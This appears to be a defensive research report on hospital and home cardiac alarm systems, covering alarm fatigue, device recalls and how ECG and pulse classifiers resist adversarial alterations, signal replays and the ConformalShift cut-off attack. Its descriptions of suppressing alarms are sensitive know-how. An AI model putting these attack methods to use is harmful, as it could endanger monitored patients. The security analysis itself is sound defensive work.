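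Guidelines call for hospital patients in cardiac arrest to receive a shock within two minutes. Chan and colleagues examined 6,789 cardiac arrests at 369 US hospitals in *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2008). According to HealthDay's *Defibrillation comes late in 30 percent of hospital cases*, the shock came late in 30.1% of cases, and 22.2% of those patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 39.3% of those shocked promptly.

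Delay may not explain the whole gap of 17 percentage points, because patients who wait longer may also be sicker. *Improving vasopressor use in cardiac arrest* describes a comparison of 9,011 matched pairs of hospital patients. Those who received adrenaline before the shock typically waited three minutes for it, and 25.2% survived. The others received the shock at once, and 29.9% survived. The drug itself could account for some of this gap of about five points. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found no link between delay and survival among 477 children. Half of them received a shock within a minute, so there may have been too few long waits to detect a link.

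The harm from missing ventricular tachycardia is harder to estimate, because most episodes end by themselves. Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues (2023), in *Ventricular tachycardia and in-hospital mortality in the intensive care unit*, followed 5,679 intensive-care admissions. Patients with at least one true episode died in hospital within 30 days at a 39% higher rate than the others, after adjustment for age, sex and several illnesses. True ventricular tachycardia is therefore a sign that a patient is at higher risk of death, but the study did not test whether a faster response would have saved these patients.

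Low oxygen usually leaves more time to respond than cardiac arrest, though a severe lack of oxygen can stop the heart. A fall seldom kills within minutes, but someone who cannot get up for several hours may become cold and dehydrated and suffer muscle damage. Each minute of delay matters less after a fall than in cardiac arrest, but a person who lives alone may wait far longer for help.

### Two failures without an attacker

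Two recent recalls show what lost warnings and false readings can do. Nobody tampered with either product.

The first case involves a Philips service for people who wear a heart monitor at home. Software receives their ECG events, and technicians review them and notify the doctor if necessary. From July 2022 to July 2024, some events never reached a technician because an analysis step was switched off, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The algorithm had already identified these events, which included ventricular tachycardia and pauses in the heartbeat. Some met the criteria for notifying the doctor.

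The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. These reports do not establish that an earlier warning would have prevented each injury. The fault affected events over two years, which suggests that a missing warning is hard to notice, because a doctor who receives no notification has no obvious reason to ask for one. The service is not meant for patients whose arrhythmias require hospital monitoring, so the same fault on a ward could do more harm per lost event.

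In the second recall, Abbott warned in November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the true blood glucose. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* states that by 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that all seven deaths occurred in other countries.

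A falsely low glucose reading can set off a low-glucose alarm in someone whose glucose is normal, or keep the high-glucose alarm silent in someone whose glucose is rising. The FDA warns that patients may respond by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin, both of which raise their true glucose level. In 2024, some sensors gave falsely high readings, which can lead to dangerously low blood sugar, for example if the patient takes insulin to correct them. *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (Epocrates, 2024) reports two injuries and no deaths from that fault.

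The recalls are evidence of how much harm wrong signals and lost warnings can do, but they do not indicate how likely an attack is. The FDA knows of no patient harmed in the cases that prompted its cybersecurity alerts.

### What a false alarm sets off

Needless treatment is the most direct harm. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked 988 ECGs from Swedish health centres that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter. The label was wrong in 89. Twelve of these patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and ten went to an emergency department. None had a major bleed. A false alarm for ventricular fibrillation is less likely to end in wrong treatment, because the nurse who arrives can see that the patient is awake.

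Wrong alarms also use up staff attention. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse took to reach or look into the room when an alarm sounded and no clinician was inside. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The next table groups these alarms by the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

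| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times rose across the whole range. On the ward, the typical response time barely changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took far longer. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. Only five of the 2,445 alarms for clinical conditions were for critical arrhythmias, and all five were false, so the study provides little evidence about how nurses respond to a real asystole alarm.

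According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time*, a later video study at a children's hospital found a similar median response time of 10.4 minutes on a medical unit. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms there needed action.

In three Swedish emergency departments, extra alarms did little to delay staff in confirming the most severe ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms, such as asystole, at the bedside in a median of 11 seconds, and every 128 extra alarms an hour added one second. They confirmed less severe alarms in a median of 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. Confirmation times do not measure how quickly patients were treated, and the data do not show which alarms were true.

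Alarm design may explain part of the difference. The Swedish monitors beep differently for each level of severity, and a central screen stands next to the team's workstation. Nurses at the children's hospital also received a text message, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor". Frequent minor alarms may do less damage if staff can tell them from severe ones, but that advantage would disappear if there were many false severe alarms.

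Someone trying to slow the staff by creating alarms would need many of them. The San Francisco monitors produced about 16 audible alarms per bed every two hours, well below the 80 in the slowest group at the children's hospital. A sudden jump of that size might also lead staff to replace the sensor or call a technician.

Patients have died after staff ignored alarms, even with no attacker involved. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related patient injuries, 80 of them fatal, from January 2009 to June 2012, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses silenced, ignored, switched off or were slow to answer 61% of alarms before training and 53% after. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*,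 a 2026 review, cites research in which 75% to 79% of nurses reported stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms.

### Who would notice?

Staff are most likely to notice a wrong alarm in intensive care. The heart rate there can come from the ECG, an arterial line or the PPG (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008, *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*), and the clinical team often sees signs of rapid change directly. Across 200 US hospitals, the odds of a late shock were also about half as high in intensive care as elsewhere, according to NEJM Clinician.

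Staff can miss true alarms, though. Prasad and colleagues cite a study of 1,786 ventricular tachycardia alarms in which about 1% were true, and clinicians recognised none of the true ones. Some of those episodes may have been too short to see.

On a ward, a patient whose alarm has been silenced is in much the same position as one without a monitor. Go, Shin and colleagues reviewed 996 ward patients in Seoul who had cardiac arrests (abstract, *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, 2020). Someone witnessed the arrest in 93.8% of monitored patients and 57.4% of unmonitored ones. *Survival and long-term outcomes following in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that 26 of 40 ward arrests in a Swiss hospital were witnessed. A patient with a silenced alarm may be slightly worse off than an unmonitored one, because staff who trust the monitor may look in less often.

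Monitored patients also survive cardiac arrest more often. *Management and prevention of in-hospital cardiac arrest* cites adjusted survival rates of 19.3% on monitored wards and 10.6% in unmonitored beds. In Sweden, ECG monitoring at the time of collapse was associated with a 38% lower death rate over 30 days, according to *Prediction and monitoring of in-hospital cardiac arrest*. Hospitals choose which patients to monitor, so monitoring alone does not explain these differences.

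A person alone at home has no nurse nearby and no second signal to check the first against. If a watch fails to call for help, the next chance of getting it may be when a relative phones the following day.

### Do clinicians overrule a confident system?

Doctors often reject advice that is plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, chose drug doses, and then saw what they believed were an AI system's recommendations. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred to a senior colleague. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, the doctors changed their minds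 only 5% of the time.

The conditions made it easier for the doctors to reject unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was under time pressure, and each doctor had settled on a dose before seeing the AI's. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but no more often at the patient monitor or chart, so they apparently did not go back to the patient's data to investigate.

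Doctors do much worse with plausible errors. The Swedish ECG study had the health-centre doctors' own readings for 77 of the wrong computer labels, and the doctors had accepted 36 of them. In the nine cases where a doctor consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the label. Lindow and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which trainee doctors read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. A correct interpretation raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%, while a wrong one lowered it from 57% to 48%.

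Doctors' experience offers uneven protection against wrong automated readings. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, doctors with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the computer's readings. The share was 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years' experience, but 28.4% among those with more than 36 years.

When a monitor wrongly reports a normal rhythm with high confidence, the reading seems plausible because most patients have a normal rhythm most of the time. No alarm sounds, so nothing prompts the nurse to question it.

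### An illustrative estimate

The harm from suppression depends on four factors:

Extra deaths = emergencies × share suppressed × share nobody else catches in time × added risk of death from delay

The table applies this to 1,000 cardiac arrests in each setting, all treatable with a shock and all occurring while someone is altering the signal. The suppressed share of 40% is close to what a two-second replay of the PPG achieved against the agreement rule, although an attacker would have to sustain the attack for as long as the emergency lasted. The 43% of ward arrests that nobody catches is based on unmonitored patients in Seoul, and the 17 percentage points of added risk come from the US comparison of prompt and late shocks. The other figures are assumptions, including that 10% of people at home would survive if the alarm worked and almost none would if it did not.

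| Setting | Share suppressed | Nobody else catches it | Added risk of death | Extra deaths per 1,000 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 40% | 5% | 17 points | 3 |
| Ward with a central station | 40% | 43% | 17 points | 29 |
| Alone at home | 40% | 95% | 10 points | 38 |

When an arrest alarm is silenced in intensive care, the outcome depends mainly on whether staff notice the arrest directly or through the other signals. If they missed 20% of these arrests instead of 5%, the extra deaths would rise from 3 to 14. An attacker could cause such an increase by altering several signals at once.

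On the ward, the length of the delay matters most. With the five-percentage-point gap from the adrenaline comparison, the estimate falls to about 8 or 9 deaths. It would rise to 68 if all the patients whose alarms were silenced were found too late, because they would lose the entire 39% chance of survival that a prompt shock offers.

Arrests are also about three times as frequent per bed-day in intensive care as on a monitored ward, according to the rates in *Management and prevention of in-hospital cardiac arrest*. Counting per bed-day would therefore reduce the gap between the two settings from about ninefold to threefold.

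At home, almost nobody else can catch the error, so the harm depends on how likely the rescue was to succeed. If a neighbour with a defibrillator raised survival with a working alarm from 10% to 30%, silencing the alarm would cause 114 deaths instead of 38.

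## Can the classifier, or a detector beside it, be made to resist?

Two technical methods could prevent harm when nobody else is likely to notice a silenced alarm. The classifier could recognise the emergency despite the altered signal, or a second program could detect the alteration. Researchers have tried both, and how well they work depends heavily on how the attacker changes the signal.

### Training on altered signals

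Adversarial training makes attacks part of the classifier's education. For each training recording x with true label y, a program searches for the change δ, no larger than a set limit ε, that raises the classifier's error L the most. The classifier f then adjusts its weights θ to reduce that worst-case error:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ up to size ε ]

The two steps alternate throughout training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, call this the main defence for signals that vary over time, but note that it is slow and comes with no guarantee.

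Jia and Liao tried it on ECG networks. Their SCAR attack adds one fixed pattern of slow, smooth bumps, at most 0.2 millivolts high, to every recording. The pattern misled the network they computed it for on 82.46% of recordings, and 90.2% of the successful attacks produced the label "heart attack". They compared SCAR with a standard attack that computes a new, noise-like change for each recording. The undefended network withstood that attack only 4.1% of the time.

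Training on the noise-like attack also protected the network against SCAR, with 90.2% robustness, but training on SCAR gave only 2.98% robustness against the noise-like attack. A likely reason is that a network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern, whereas an attack computed separately for each recording can exploit any remaining weakness. A hospital that trained its classifier only on lifelike forgeries would therefore still be exposed to cruder attacks.

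Jia and Liao recommend training on both kinds of attack. The resulting network had 90.2% robustness, but it classified only 71.2% of unaltered recordings correctly. Attacks are rare, so the lower accuracy would affect nearly all patients, while few would ever need the protection. The 90.2% figure also appears in the paper for three different measurements, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on it.

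The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, trained a network on the same public ECG collection, using the smooth attack that Han and colleagues had developed. The training barely changed the F1 score on unaltered recordings (0.795, compared with 0.796 without it) and raised the score under attack from 0.532 to 0.712. But they tested the network on the same kind of attack they had used in training, so the result does not show how it would cope with another.

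That uncertainty affects every defence supported only by testing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that surviving an attack shows only that this particular attack found no harmful change. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked effective.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of the signal, classifies them all, and takes the most common label as its answer. A small alteration to the signal barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most of them get the same label as before.

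Cohen and his co-authors proved that the winning class cannot change as long as the size of the alteration stays below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the signal values.

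Suppose the noise is 0.1 millivolts, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then R = 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128 millivolts. If an attacker spreads the alteration evenly over ten seconds of ECG, or 2,500 values, the guarantee covers a shift of up to 0.128 / √2,500, or about 0.0026 millivolts per value, which is about one four-hundredth of the height of a one-millivolt QRS complex. The harmful shift in the earlier example was 0.02 millivolts per value, nearly eight times as large.

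Smoothing would not have helped in that example anyway. Cohen and his co-authors show that a smoothed single-layer classifier gives exactly the same answers as the original. The vote would correctly certify that the true signal can tolerate shifts of up to 0.008 millivolts per value, but the original classifier already had this margin. With a many-layered network, smoothing can change the answers and may remove some weaknesses.

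More noise gives a larger guarantee but also hides more of the signal. In tests on photographs, raising the noise level from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that, for a broad family of noise types, the largest guaranteed shift per value shrinks with the square root of the number of values in the signal. Quadrupling the number of values therefore halves the guaranteed shift, unless the classifier can also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues found that higher-resolution photographs tolerate more noise, and the same might be true of an ECG recorded at a higher rate.

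The program must also estimate pA from a limited number of votes. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 93.3%, which gives an R of 0.150 millivolts in the example. With 1,000 unanimous copies, R rises to 0.246 millivolts. Jia and Liao argue in *CPR* that classifying so many copies takes too long for live monitoring. This probably depends on the equipment. The network in *DSTAN-Med* takes less than a millisecond per window on an ordinary processor, so it could classify a thousand copies in under a second, although its windows are much shorter than ten seconds of ECG. The objection is stronger for a battery-powered patch.

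Dong and colleagues found that smoothing gave only modest protection on signals that vary over time, and sometimes failed to stop an attack. They improved smoothing by masking random parts of each signal during training and combining the network's predictions under several fixed masks. This enlarged the guaranteed radius for two of the three network designs they tested.

### Why the guarantee cannot cover a replay

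*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, describes them as covering additive perturbations, meaning small amounts added to the signal. A replay changes the signal far more than that. A triangular QRS complex one millivolt high and a tenth of a second wide has a size of about 2.9 millivolts by the measure used for R, so removing or inserting one such beat changes the signal by more than 20 times the 0.128 millivolts in the example. Stretching the signal to slow the apparent heart rate also moves whole beats, so it usually exceeds the limit too.

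Cohen and his co-authors also proved that the votes alone cannot guarantee the answer beyond R, because for any larger alteration, some classifier would give the same votes on the true signal but a different answer on the altered one.

A much larger R would still not solve the problem, because the program computes the guarantee from the signal it receives. If a normal rhythm were replayed while the patient was in ventricular fibrillation, the program would give a valid guarantee that small changes to the replayed signal could not alter its answer.

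### Ignoring what lies between heartbeats

CPR is meant to match smoothing without the repeated votes. It separates the heartbeat in an ECG (the P wave, QRS complex and T wave) from the background between those waves. One part of the network learns to represent the heartbeat and another the background. During training, the program combines one recording's heartbeat with another's background and requires the heartbeat's representation to stay the same. The diagnosis then depends on the heartbeat, and each recording needs only one pass through the network.

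The table gives results from *CPR* on unaltered recordings and under the smooth attack.

| Defence | F1 score, unaltered | F1 score, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Simple smoothing filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Noise-removal program (CardioDefense) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

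The noise-removal program did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao explain that it preserves the smooth changes, which look like part of the heartbeat. A hospital could therefore weaken a classifier by adding a cleaning step that works well against ordinary interference.

CPR and randomised smoothing have matching scores under one attack, but only smoothing comes with a guarantee for changes up to a known size. Jia and Liao nonetheless write that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of smoothing. Their mathematical argument for CPR covers changes confined to the background, but a smooth attack can alter the heartbeat itself. The argument also relies on a simplified, single-layer version of the network.

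CPR's advantage over an undefended network shrank on recordings from another collection, where it scored 0.437 under attack and the undefended network scored 0.392. CPR also assumes that there is a heartbeat to isolate. Ventricular fibrillation has no QRS complexes and asystole may be a nearly flat line, so life-critical alarms for these rhythms would need another way to identify which parts of the signal matter.

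### Detectors trained on steadier patients

A detector beside the classifier usually learns what is normal from many patients' data. Elnawawy and colleagues suspected that this makes the detector too tolerant, because if some of those patients often have high glucose, a forged high reading looks like ordinary variation.

The ROAST method first simulates an attack on each patient's readings. It scores every moment by squaring the difference between the true and altered readings, then multiplying by a weight that reflects how closely that reading is associated with the outcome the network predicts. It then divides the patients into two groups according to how their scores change over time. The detector trains only on the group that the attack affects less, using their genuine data and altered copies of it. The copies keep the detector from treating every slight irregularity as an attack.

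Elnawawy and colleagues tested three main detectors on data for predicting glucose, death in hospital and sepsis. They measured recall, the share of altered data that a detector flags. Compared with training on genuine data from everyone, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% when the attacker had limited knowledge of the prediction network, and by 3.93% when the attacker had full knowledge and used a simple one-step attack. These increases are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 counts as 16%.

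One of the nine combinations of detector and data set gained 89.8%, which accounts for much of the first average. The other eight gained about 7% on average. Against an attack that refines its change over several steps, ROAST had a recall of 0.62, slightly lower than the 0.65 from training on genuine and altered data from all patients.

With training on the less vulnerable patients, recall for the more vulnerable group rose from 0.65 to 0.71, averaged over all the data sets, four attacks and five detectors. The detectors still missed more than a quarter of that group's altered data. The glucose data came from only 12 patients, three of them in the less vulnerable group, so the grouping there may not generalise.

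The false flags are a greater obstacle to using these detectors on a ward. The researchers configured four of the five detectors on the assumption that half the data were attacks. With the one-step attack, about 46% of one detector's flags were still false, and another detector's share of false flags rose from 40% to 61% after ROAST training. Where nearly all readings are genuine, false flags would greatly outnumber true ones.

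All the simulated attackers were also unaware of the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew about it could look for changes that mislead the prediction network without triggering the detector.

### Limits on what counts as plausible

*DSTAN-Med* adds medical knowledge to its detector, which looks for readings that do not fit the other signals or their own recent trend. If the detector flags an attack, a second step checks the readings against fixed limits.

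| Bedside reading | Accepted range | Largest accepted change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 20 to 300 a minute | 5 |
| Oxygen saturation | 50% to 100% | 1 percentage point |
| Breathing rate | 4 to 70 a minute | 2.5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 50 to 260 mmHg | 7.5 |

The program uses the limits only to cancel the detector's flags, which it does when all readings are in range and have changed slowly enough. This raised the share of flags that were correct by 3.6 to 4.2 percentage points on three data sets. The complete system found 68.2% to 73.3% of the mildest attacks.

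*DSTAN-Med* argues that an attacker on the network could not deceive staff and also stay within the limits without detailed knowledge of the patient's condition, but McAfee's demonstration suggests otherwise. A substitute monitor that reports a steady heart rate of 80 beats a minute does both, so if the other readings were also plausible, the program would cancel a correct flag. The program would also keep a wrong flag if the detector mistook a stopped heart or apnoea for an attack, because a heart rate or breathing rate of zero is outside the accepted range.

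In the tests, the limits caused almost no loss of sensitivity, which is surprising because a small, constant offset would often satisfy them. The tests also covered only attacks that altered one signal at a time, by an attacker who knew nothing about how the detector worked. When an attacker replays two signals together, even detectors that compare them do little better than chance. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins expect that detecting such attacks will require evidence from outside the waveform.

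### Listing every plausible class

Conformal prediction accepts that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and asks which other answers remain plausible. It turns the classifier's probabilities into a set of classes in four steps:

1. Collect calibration recordings whose true classes are known.
2. Give each recording a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to its true class.
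3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off q that covers the desired share of them, for example 90%.
4. For a new signal, list every class for which 1 − p is at most q.

If q is 0.95, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 5%. A heartbeat that the classifier rates 92% likely to be normal and 8% likely to be ventricular gets both labels, and a monitor could treat it as a possible ventricular beat.

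The set can also be empty. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) applies the method to the pulse trace. It takes two classes in the set to mean that the signal is ambiguous, and an empty set to suggest that the signal differs substantially from the calibration recordings. An empty set could therefore be a useful warning of a loose sensor or a crude forgery.

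Neither result helps with a confident error. If an alteration makes the classifier output "normal rhythm, 99%", no other class reaches the 5% cut-off, so the prediction set contains only "normal". Conformal prediction can include an emergency that the classifier ranked second if its probability reaches the cut-off, but an attacker can push that probability lower by continuing to alter the signal after the classification has changed.

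Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true class at the chosen rate, averaged over many signals, provided that new signals resemble the calibration recordings. That assumption can fail without an attacker. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on EEG recordings with six classes of event. With a target of 80%, the standard version included the true class only 53% of the time, even though the same patients could appear in the calibration and test data. A version that set the cut-off from the most similar calibration recordings reached 87%. When the test contained only patients absent from the calibration data, as a newly admitted patient would be, every version fell well short of its target.

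Deliberate changes also break the guarantee. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), computed perturbations caused ordinary prediction sets to miss the true class more often than promised. Sets built to allow for perturbations up to a chosen size remained reliable within that size. As with randomised smoothing, this size limit excludes replays.

### When the cut-off keeps changing

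One response to changing patients is to let the cut-off adapt. The heartbeat monitor that Vashagh and Vashagh attacked does this, with a separate cut-off, q, for each class. If the monitor's set of possible labels for a ventricular beat left out "ventricular", the monitor raises q by 0.072 after the doctor's verdict, which makes later sets more inclusive. If the set included "ventricular", the monitor lowers q by 0.008, so nine correct sets offset one miss.

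Without an attacker, this worked well. The sets recovered 70.0% of the ventricular beats one classifier had missed and 73.2% of those another had missed. The answers were less precise, averaging 1.55 classes per beat for the first classifier and 1.22 for the second. If a monitor treated every set containing "ventricular" as a warning, recovering some of these beats would also mean more false alarms.

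The ConformalShift attack exploits the uneven adjustments. It delays verdicts on missed beats and brings forward verdicts on covered ones, so q is lower when the chosen beat arrives. In the case described earlier, q fell by 0.079, roughly the effect of delaying the verdict on one missed beat and bringing forward the verdict on one covered beat.

The success rates of four in six and six in ten come from so few beats that the true rates could be well under half (the 95% confidence intervals are 30% to 90% and 31% to 83%). On the full set of test records, the attack succeeded on 17 of 27 and 35 of 71 beats, but Vashagh and Vashagh had used some of those records to design it. They also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the monitor. Their tests targeted single beats, not the run of beats that sets off a ventricular tachycardia alarm.

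Limiting how far events can move weakened the attack. Reducing the maximum shift from eight places to four cut the number of hidden beats from four of the six to one, though on a second database the number fell only from five of 15 to four. Vashagh and Vashagh also suggest authenticating each event's time, rejecting verdicts that arrive too late and limiting sudden changes in the cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, the attacker would have no verdicts to reorder, but the monitor could no longer adapt to a patient whose heartbeats differ from the calibration data.

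## How can an alarm system survive one wrong classification?

An alarm system can survive a wrong classification if no single classification decides whether the alarm sounds. A designer can combine several channels, each made up of a signal and the program that classifies it, or limit how much any one channel can affect the alarm.

### Letting channels vote

Suppose each channel detects 90% of emergencies and wrongly reports one in 10% of ordinary checks, and the channels err independently. If the alarm needs both of two channels, it sounds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of emergencies. If either channel is enough, it stays silent only when both miss, so it sounds in 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. If it needs at least two of three, it sounds in

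3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

of emergencies. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in these formulas gives the false alarm rates. The last two columns of the table show what happens when an attacker keeps one channel silent or forces it to report an emergency.

| The alarm needs | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Caught, one channel silenced | False alarms, one channel forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
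| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 90% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 81% | 19% |

Requiring both channels to signal an emergency gives the fewest false alarms, but anyone can suppress the alarm by silencing one channel, as a replayed pulse trace did in the benchmark by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins. If either channel can trigger the alarm, the patient is protected when one is silenced, but an attacker can set off false alarms at will. Requiring two of three channels limits both kinds of damage, but an attacker who controls two can still control the alarm, and missed emergencies still rise from 28 to 190 per 1,000 when one channel falls silent.

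These rates are only illustrative. A monitor that checks its signals every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day. Even a 2.8% false-alarm rate would produce about 240 false alarms per patient each day, more than all the audible alarms from an average San Francisco bed.

### Channels that fail together

The calculation is wrong if the channels tend to err at the same time. Suppose each channel still misses 10% of emergencies, but half of those misses come from a cause that makes every channel miss together. The either-of-two rule then misses 5.3% of emergencies instead of 1%, and the two-of-three rule misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%. Adding more channels would not bring the miss rate below 5%.

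On a ward, a single cause often disturbs several signals at once. In the San Francisco case that looked like toothbrushing, the same arm movement disturbed six ECG leads and the breathing signal, so a vote among those leads would have confirmed a false alarm. Clifford and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that noise also depends on the patient's condition, because activity both raises the heart rate and disturbs the sensors.

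An attacker who controls shared equipment can alter several signals at once. In the Swedish patch system, an attacker who controls the server can alter every lead, and one who controls a gateway that relays both ECG and PPG can alter both. Two classifiers on separate computers can also share a weakness, since a perturbation computed for one often misleads another.

A useful second channel needs a different kind of sensor, its own route to the alarm and separately developed software. This costs money and can reduce the patient's comfort or mobility. An arterial line gives an excellent independent pulse signal, but few ward patients would need one for any other reason.

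### What a filter may do to an alarm

An alarm filter can remove most false alarms, but a single confident error can also silence a true one. A designer could instead let the filter lower an alarm's priority but never silence it. The protection this gives depends on what staff hear at each priority.

The IEC's alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, defines three priority levels. Under its first amendment (IEC, 2012), manufacturers are to assign them according to how bad the harm could be and how soon it could begin.

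| If nobody responds | Harm begins before staff can usually act | Staff usually have time to act | Harm begins later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

An arrhythmia that could kill gets high priority even if staff usually have time to treat it. According to the second amendment (IEC, 2020), staff should interrupt their work for a high-priority alarm, rearrange it for a medium-priority one and plan future work around a low-priority one.

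IEC (2006), the edition that these amendments modify, specifies a burst of ten sound pulses for high priority, three for medium, and one or two for low. The low-priority sound is optional, so a filter that lowers an alarm to low priority may silence it, leaving only a steady light or a line of text. To keep life-critical alarms audible, the designer would have to prevent the filter from lowering them below medium priority.

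In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, the filter silenced 824, about seven of which were true. With a limit at medium priority, staff would still hear all 824, but as less urgent alarms. They would have a chance to catch the seven true alarms, but the ward would lose much of the quiet that the filter was meant to bring.

Staff may also respond too slowly to a lowered alarm. Under the 2020 amendment, a low-priority alarm that needs a high-priority response has the wrong priority. One remedy is a timer that restores the original priority if nobody responds within, say, 20 seconds. The 2012 amendment recommends something similar for low-priority alarms that staff leave unattended. The timer would delay the full warning for the seven true alarms by up to 20 seconds, and false alarms that lasted longer than that would return at full volume.

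The standard gives filters more freedom. *Subclause 6.2*, part of the guidance on the standard, permits an algorithm to reassess an alarm that has already sounded and perhaps cancel it. It also recommends that manufacturers validate such algorithms for the expected staff and setting. The 2006 edition requires the instructions for use to outline how the system determines alarms, including by neural network, and how it changes their priority or delay. A hospital can therefore learn in general terms that a filter has this power, but an outline would not show how the filter behaves on an altered signal.

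If a designer does want the filter to cancel alarms, high confidence should not be enough. The system could also require a second channel to find no emergency. The alarm then sounds unless both channels report "normal", which is the either-of-two rule. In the worked example, an attacker who makes one channel report "normal" lowers detection from 99% to 90% rather than to zero. However, the rule raises the false alarm rate to 19%, almost twice that of one channel alone.

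The second channel must also give positive evidence that the patient is safe. If the signal is missing or poor, the alarm should keep sounding, as in the sample program from the 2015 challenge.

### A simple alarm beside the classifier

A system can also run a fixed-limit alarm that the classifier cannot overrule, which might sound after several seconds without a heartbeat. *Definition 3.1*, another part of the guidance, covers both numerical thresholds and algorithms with several inputs.

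A fixed limit is easier to test than a neural network, and a perturbation designed for the network may not affect the limit. The ECG attack by Chen and colleagues barely changed the intervals between heartbeats, so a program that counts beats would probably have reached the same result on the altered trace as on the original. But a replay attack replaces the heartbeats themselves, so a fallback that reads the same ECG would count the replayed beats.

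The fallback therefore gives more protection if it reads a different signal and sounds at the bedside. For the man in the invented case, it could be a finger clip with its own alarm. In ventricular fibrillation, the clip would lose his pulse even if the server was still receiving last night's normal rhythm. The clip would still miss ventricular tachycardia in a patient who keeps a pulse.

False alarms are again the main drawback, as the benchmark's simple ECG-only program showed. The designer can make the fallback less sensitive than the main alarm, for example by having it wait eight seconds for a heartbeat instead of four. It would then miss short pauses but still respond to a lasting arrest, four seconds later than the main alarm would.

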